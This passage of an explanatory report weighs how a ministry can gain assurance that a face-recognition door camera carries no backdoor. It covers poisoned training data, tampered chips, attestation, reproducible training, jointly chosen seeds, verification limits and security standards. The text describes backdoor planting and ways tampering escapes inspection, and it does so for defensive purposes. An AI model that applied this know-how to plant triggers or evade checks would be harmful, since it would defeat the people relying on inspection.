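| The device never allows certain listed outcomes | Inherent | Review and testing of a simple controller | An outcome missing from the list |
| The component running is the one examined | Technical | Signed files, repeatable builds and a second chip for comparison | Tampering that affects both chips |
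| The data, weights and random numbers have a known origin | Technical, and legal if the records are secret | A repeated training run with random numbers the supplier could not choose | Poisoned pictures in the recorded data |
| Inspection covered a stated range of weaknesses | Inherent, and legal if the licence forbids inspection | White-box scans with measured detection rates, and proofs for narrow cases | Triggers outside the range |
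| Containment limits the harm if everything else fails | Inherent | Tests with a deliberately hostile model | Wrong identifications that nothing outside the camera can detect |
| Every update reopens the claims it affects | Technical | Version records and repeated tests | Repairs too urgent to wait for tests |

The list of forbidden outcomes comes first because the other claims depend on it. Analysts can draw it up with HAZOP, an established method in which they ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For the door camera, a late answer keeps staff waiting and a missing one could trap them in a fire. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra conditions, such as "is a lie". The ministry should also ask what would happen if an enemy chose the camera's answer. This question leads directly to the rule that a match alone must never open the server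 hall.

### Is the camera running the model that the laboratory examined?

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The manufacturer signs the hash, and checking the signature takes seconds. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they make available to others. A manufacturer that seals the model inside the camera could argue that it has made no such component available.

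A correct file does not guarantee correct behaviour. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes attacks in which other software on the same machine intercepts the model's function calls and changes them, while the stored model stays intact. Remote attestation is a partial answer. The ministry sends the camera a random number *N*, and a protected part of its chip replies with

signature( hash of the loaded software and model, *N* )

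The fresh number stops the camera from replaying an old reply, but the ministry still has to trust the chip that makes the measurement. HAMLOCK showed in simulation that a tampered chip can give the wrong answer even when the model is clean.

An owner who has the weights can make a stronger check by running them on a second chip from another maker, with another compiler. The camera sends each picture to both chips, and the door opens only if both find a match. A backdoor in one chip or one compiler would then fail to open the door, and the disagreement would expose it. Small rounding differences could also make the chips disagree about faces very close to the threshold *t*, but a guard could settle those cases. The second chip doesn't help if the backdoor is in the weights, because both chips would compute the attacker's answer.

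The examined model goes through compression and compilation before it becomes the installed program. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* argues that assurance must cover the whole route from source code through the compiler to the hardware. A laboratory can check those steps by rebuilding the installed file, as Huawei's inspectors tried to do, only if each step always gives the same output from the same input. The survey also describes Batch Isolation Checker, a tool that attaches a short, machine-checkable proof to each compilation step. The tool checks whether inputs in a batch can affect one another, so its proof would not rule out backdoors in general.

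### Where did the model come from?

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For the door camera, it would name the base model, the photograph collections, the training code and the compiler. The list is easy to produce if the manufacturer kept records from the start, but may be impossible to produce without them. It is still an unverified claim by the manufacturer, although a signature shows who made the claim.

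*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds conventional supply-chain defences insufficient for AI, partly because a model can descend from several others and depend on their behaviour. It also cites a result by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that contaminating 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in one type of model. That would be 500 photographs in a collection of five million, and a complete list of sources would not identify them. But if someone later reports that a source was poisoned, the manufacturer can check whether it used that source, which is ETSI's stated reason for recording sources.

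Repeating the training is much stronger evidence. If a laboratory starts with the recorded data and code and gets exactly the same weights, nobody edited them afterwards. Until recently, tiny rounding differences between chips made an exact match unlikely. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to get one. The trainer calculates at higher precision than needed, rounds the results at set points in the calculation, and records which way it rounded borderline values so that the auditor can round them the same way. The researchers exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50 on three different Nvidia graphics chips. ResNet-50 is an image network with about 23 million weights, similar in size to many face models.

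The main cost is a second training run. If training takes eight chips two days, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $770, plus storage for the rounding records. A laboratory could save money by repeating only some of the stretches between saved copies of the model. But if an attacker tampered with one stretch out of 100 and the laboratory repeated ten at random, it would have only a 10% chance of including that stretch. Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle than money, since the photographs show real people and the manufacturer may not be allowed to hand them over.

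A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that problem. It lets a manufacturer prove that it trained a model correctly on a fixed set of data without revealing the model or the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated this for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof takes a fraction of a second to check but about 15 minutes to produce for each training step, with 16 pictures per step. At that speed, one pass through five million photographs would take

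5,000,000 / 16 × 15 minutes ≈ 9 years

and training usually needs many passes. For now, the proofs suit much smaller training runs.

Both methods show that the manufacturer followed the recorded procedure, including any random numbers it chose. Since some of the undetectable backdoors depend on chosen random numbers, the buyer should help to choose them. The manufacturer first fixes its data and code, picks a secret number and sends the buyer the hashes of all three. The buyer replies with a number of its own, and both compute

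seed = hash( manufacturer's number, buyer's number )

All the random numbers in training then follow from this seed. The manufacturer cannot control the seed because it committed to its own number first, and it cannot try thousands of datasets to find one that suits the seed. If there are many buyers, a public source of random numbers can take the buyer's place. Generating the seed is easy, but somebody still has to repeat the training, or check a proof of it, to confirm that the manufacturer used the seed.

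Poisoned pictures are the main remaining danger in training. Kaneko's theorem limits the backdoors that altered labels can plant, but it does not rule out a simple one triggered by a badge.

### What did inspection cover?

An inspection report should state what the laboratory looked for and how often its method detects it when present. For example, it might state that the laboratory scanned the compressed model for fixed patches of up to 20 by 20 pixels, and that the same scan found 180 of 200 backdoors planted as a test. Scanners have a weak record against backdoors their designers did not anticipate, so the 90% detection rate applies only to backdoors like those 200.

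Formal verification can provide stronger assurance than testing because it proves a statement about every input in a region instead of sampling a few. The simplest method calculates the range of values each neuron can produce. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The tool repeats this calculation through the whole network. If the final range stays on the safe side of the threshold, no input in the region can produce an output that crosses it.

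The ranges tend to become too wide. For example, *a* − *a* is always zero, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the final range may be too wide to prove anything. Exact methods instead split the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though good tools can rule out most of them at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used such a method to prove properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

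Newer tools can verify some image networks with millions of weights, but usually only against very small changes to a given picture. Training a network to be easy to verify makes it less accurate. In 2022 a network built by Bohang Zhang and colleagues classified only about 55% of unaltered CIFAR10 pictures correctly. They could guarantee correct answers for about 40% of the pictures when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that guaranteed robustness has not scaled to systems such as a self-driving car's object detector.

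For the door, a tool might prove that a given picture *x* of a stranger stays safe under every small change *δ*:

*d*( *f_w*(*x* + *δ*), *e_i* ) ≥ *t* for every *i* and every |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

This covers one picture of one stranger, but not a badge, which changes a few hundred pixels by any amount. The ministry would prefer a proof that no picture of any stranger opens the door, but nobody can write a formula for which grids of pixels show a stranger. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that accurate perception matters more than robustness. The proof also has to allow for the rounding in compression and compilation.

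### Containment and updates

The ministry can test containment without knowing anything about the camera's model. An engineer replaces the model with a program that answers "match" to every picture, then tries to enter the server hall without a card. The program can also send malformed messages, try to reach the internet or refuse every member of staff. These tests take perhaps a few days' work, and their results apply to any model the camera later runs, as long as the controller and the wiring stay the same. They give no protection against a stranger with a stolen card and a working trigger.

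An update changes the model's hash, so the evidence about its origin and inspection no longer applies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the assurance case list in advance which changes require new validation. The ministry could ask the manufacturer to deliver the model and the camera's ordinary software as separate files. A repair to the network software would then leave the model's hash unchanged, and the laboratory would have less work to repeat.

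Waiting for the laboratory to examine an update is risky if the update fixes a flaw that intruders are already using. Good containment makes it safer to install the update immediately and examine it later. The ministry should also keep the last approved version, since ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

Monitoring can show that something has changed between updates. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking minor claims as early warnings. The ministry might track how often the camera disagrees with a valid card, and investigate if the rate doubles. This check could reveal a fault that appears at dusk or a bad update, but not a backdoor that somebody uses only once.

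### The camera from three suppliers

Suppose the ministry has three offers, each with the same card reader and controller at every entrance. The first supplier runs a closed service that receives an image of each face and returns "match" or "no match". The second provides open weights that the ministry can run on its own hardware, but has no training records. The third provides the weights, training photographs, code and rounding records, and used a random seed that the ministry helped to choose.

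| Claim | Closed service | Open weights, no training records | Fully documented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall never opens without a valid card | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The component running is the one examined | Fails | Holds, with a second chip | Holds, with a second chip |
| Data, weights and random numbers have a known origin | Fails | Fails | Holds, if a laboratory repeats the training |
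| Inspection covered a stated range | Fails, except for black-box tests | Holds for that range | Holds for that range and includes the data |
| Containment limits the harm | Holds for the door, fails for the pictures | Holds | Holds |
| Updates reopen the case | Fails, because the supplier can change the model unseen | Holds | Holds |
| Main risk that remains | Hidden changes, leaked faces and any backdoor | A backdoor planted before release | A backdoor planted through poisoned pictures |

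The closed service does badly mostly because nobody outside the supplier has examined it. The supplier could let an independent laboratory study the model in confidence, then use attestation to show that its server runs the same model file the laboratory studied. That would fix several of the failures, but images of people's faces would still leave the building.

Open weights give the ministry control over everything that happens after it downloads them, but its only defence against the model's maker is scanning. The scan is worth running, though the ministry should not record the result as proof of origin.

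If training is fully documented, an attacker cannot edit the finished weights or choose the random numbers unnoticed. A hostile supplier would have to poison the data, which an examiner could see by looking at the right pictures. Camera manufacturers show little sign of offering documentation this complete, so a ministry might have to commission its own model or share the cost of one with other buyers.

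Invented numbers can show how much each measure helps. Suppose that one camera in 100 from each supplier would carry a backdoor, that inspecting the weights catches 20% of backdoors, and that repeated training rules out the 60% that do not rely on poisoned data. Suppose also that one in 20 attackers who know the trigger can obtain a working card.

| Supplier | Chance of an undetected backdoor | Chance of a backdoor and an attacker with a card |
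|---|---|---|
| Closed service | 100 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Open weights | 80 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Documented training | 32 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |

On these numbers, the closed service with a card reader is safer than documented training without one, even if up to 32% of attackers could get a card. A foreign intelligence service that can plant a backdoor may well be able to steal a card too, so the ministry should not assume that the one-in-20 figure applies to its most capable enemies.

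For an ordinary server hall, open weights, a second chip and a card reader are probably the best choice, because they keep face data inside the building at a modest cost. Documented training is worth paying for when many sites share the model or when the likely attacker could easily get a card.

### What existing standards demand

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, comes closest to requiring an assurance case. The manufacturer writes a "security target" that lists its claims for a particular version of the product, and an approved laboratory checks them at one of seven levels. From the fourth level, the laboratory also examines source code. A separate grade sets how capable an attacker the laboratory must imitate. *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), a draft by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, proposed a European scheme to replace the arrangements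 between national authorities. The EU adopted the final version in 2024.

The criteria have no requirements specific to training data or weights. A laboratory could review all of the door camera's source code and learn only how the camera multiplies numbers. The manufacturer also decides what goes into the security target, unless the buyer insists on a standard set of claims. The manufacturer could promise that the camera encrypts its pictures and say nothing about whom the model admits.

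ETSI's 2025 specification deals with AI directly. It distinguishes between "shall", for requirements, and "should", for recommendations:

- Developers shall document where they obtained public training data and how they used it, and should record the address and date of each source.
- Operators that use a poorly documented model shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.
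- Developers and operators shall repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use.
- Operators and developers should use independent security testers.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The ministry could therefore buy the model without training records and still comply, if it wrote down its reasons and relied on the card reader. That seems sensible, but the softer wording on independent testing and updates is a weakness, because those are two of the supplier's claims that a buyer most needs to check.

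ETSI has since adopted the specification as a European Standard, in December 2025. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, and a companion document covers how to assess compliance. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes how the requirements were mapped to the EU AI Act. Adoption by a standards body does not in itself require manufacturers to comply, but the ministry can write the standard into its contract. ETSI also has a specification for continuously collecting evidence from AI systems that change.

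In October 2025, cyber security agencies from eight countries issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. It advises buyers to require bills of materials for AI and software, check hashes and signatures, test each new version before approving it, and consider audit rights in their contracts. It acknowledges that a hash cannot reveal changes made before the supplier published the file. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the supplier releases the components and instructions users need to build the model themselves. The advice is sound but not binding, and its recommendation to "use trusted sources" does not help a ministry decide which sources to trust.

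Avionics certification is the strictest of the four about ordinary software. DO-178C, the main standard, sorts software by how serious a failure would be. At the highest level, every requirement must trace to code and all code to a requirement, and tests must show that each condition in the code can independently change a decision. A neural network could pass such a coverage test too easily, because the same few lines of code multiply and add all the weights. A handful of pictures might exercise every line without revealing what the weights do.

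Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more general approach proposed for future American certification. Engineers would have to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the product matches the specification, and that anything in the product without a matching requirement is harmless, a property called innocuity. A backdoor is a function without a matching requirement, and in a trained model nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that don't. The European aviation regulator EASA has tried to address this problem with guidance on "learning assurance", which asks for evidence about data, training and testing.

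| Scheme | Training records | Check on the model's identity | Deliberate attackers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | No specific demand | Certificate names the product version | Yes, at a stated strength | Changes need review or a new evaluation |
| ETSI | Required for public data | Published hashes | Yes, including poisoning | New tests recommended after major changes |
| 2025 joint guidance | Advises an AI bill of materials | Advises hashes and signatures | Yes, including poisoning | Advises testing each version |
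| DO-178C | No specific demand | Strict control of software versions | Left to separate security standards | Changed software needs new evidence |

None of the four requires a supplier to prove how it trained a model. A ministry that wants repeated training or a jointly chosen seed has to ask for it in its own contract.

### How much should the case rely on the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on simple, checkable parts, an approach they call the dependability perspective. In its pure form, the assurance case does not rely on the quality of the AI component. The rival "trustworthiness" perspective depends on confidence in the model itself, gained through careful training, testing and analysis. They criticise that approach for often failing to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence is therefore needed. They also regard proposals for "guaranteed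 safe AI" based on mathematical proof as speculative.

The most developed method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. It guides engineers from the component's safety requirements and data through its training, testing and deployment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists systems to which engineers have applied such methods, including SMIRK, which brakes automatically for pedestrians. This work shows that engineers can build an orderly case for a model's ordinary performance, but it is weaker evidence about security because the tests mostly concern accidents.

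Supporters of the trustworthiness approach can cite perception, which simple outside checks cannot cover. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that if a self-driving car's guard uses AI to see the road, people need some confidence in that AI. They conclude that engineers need both approaches and that real systems lie between the two extremes.

Banerjee and Aarne, who approach the problem from security, recommend a similar mixture of methods. Secure infrastructure and audits of data and models are meant to build confidence in the model, while "AI control" assumes that certainty may never be possible and tries to block bad behaviour during use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these methods significantly underdeveloped.

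The two sides disagree less once the assurance case treats each claim separately. Well-designed tests can support an estimate of how often the door camera mistakes one staff member for another in ordinary light, so the ministry can reasonably use that figure to decide how many guards it needs. The same tests provide almost no evidence about whether the camera has a planted trigger, so the ministry should not use them to decide whether the server hall needs a card reader.

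The ministry can also narrow the camera's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest restricting AI perception to small, well-defined operating conditions. At the door, visitors could step into a booth with fixed lighting and a plain background, and remove hats, glasses and badges before the camera takes a picture. This removes the confusion at dusk and many of the triggers an attacker might wear. It would not stop an altered model that treats the intruder's bare face as the director's, so the ministry still needs the card.
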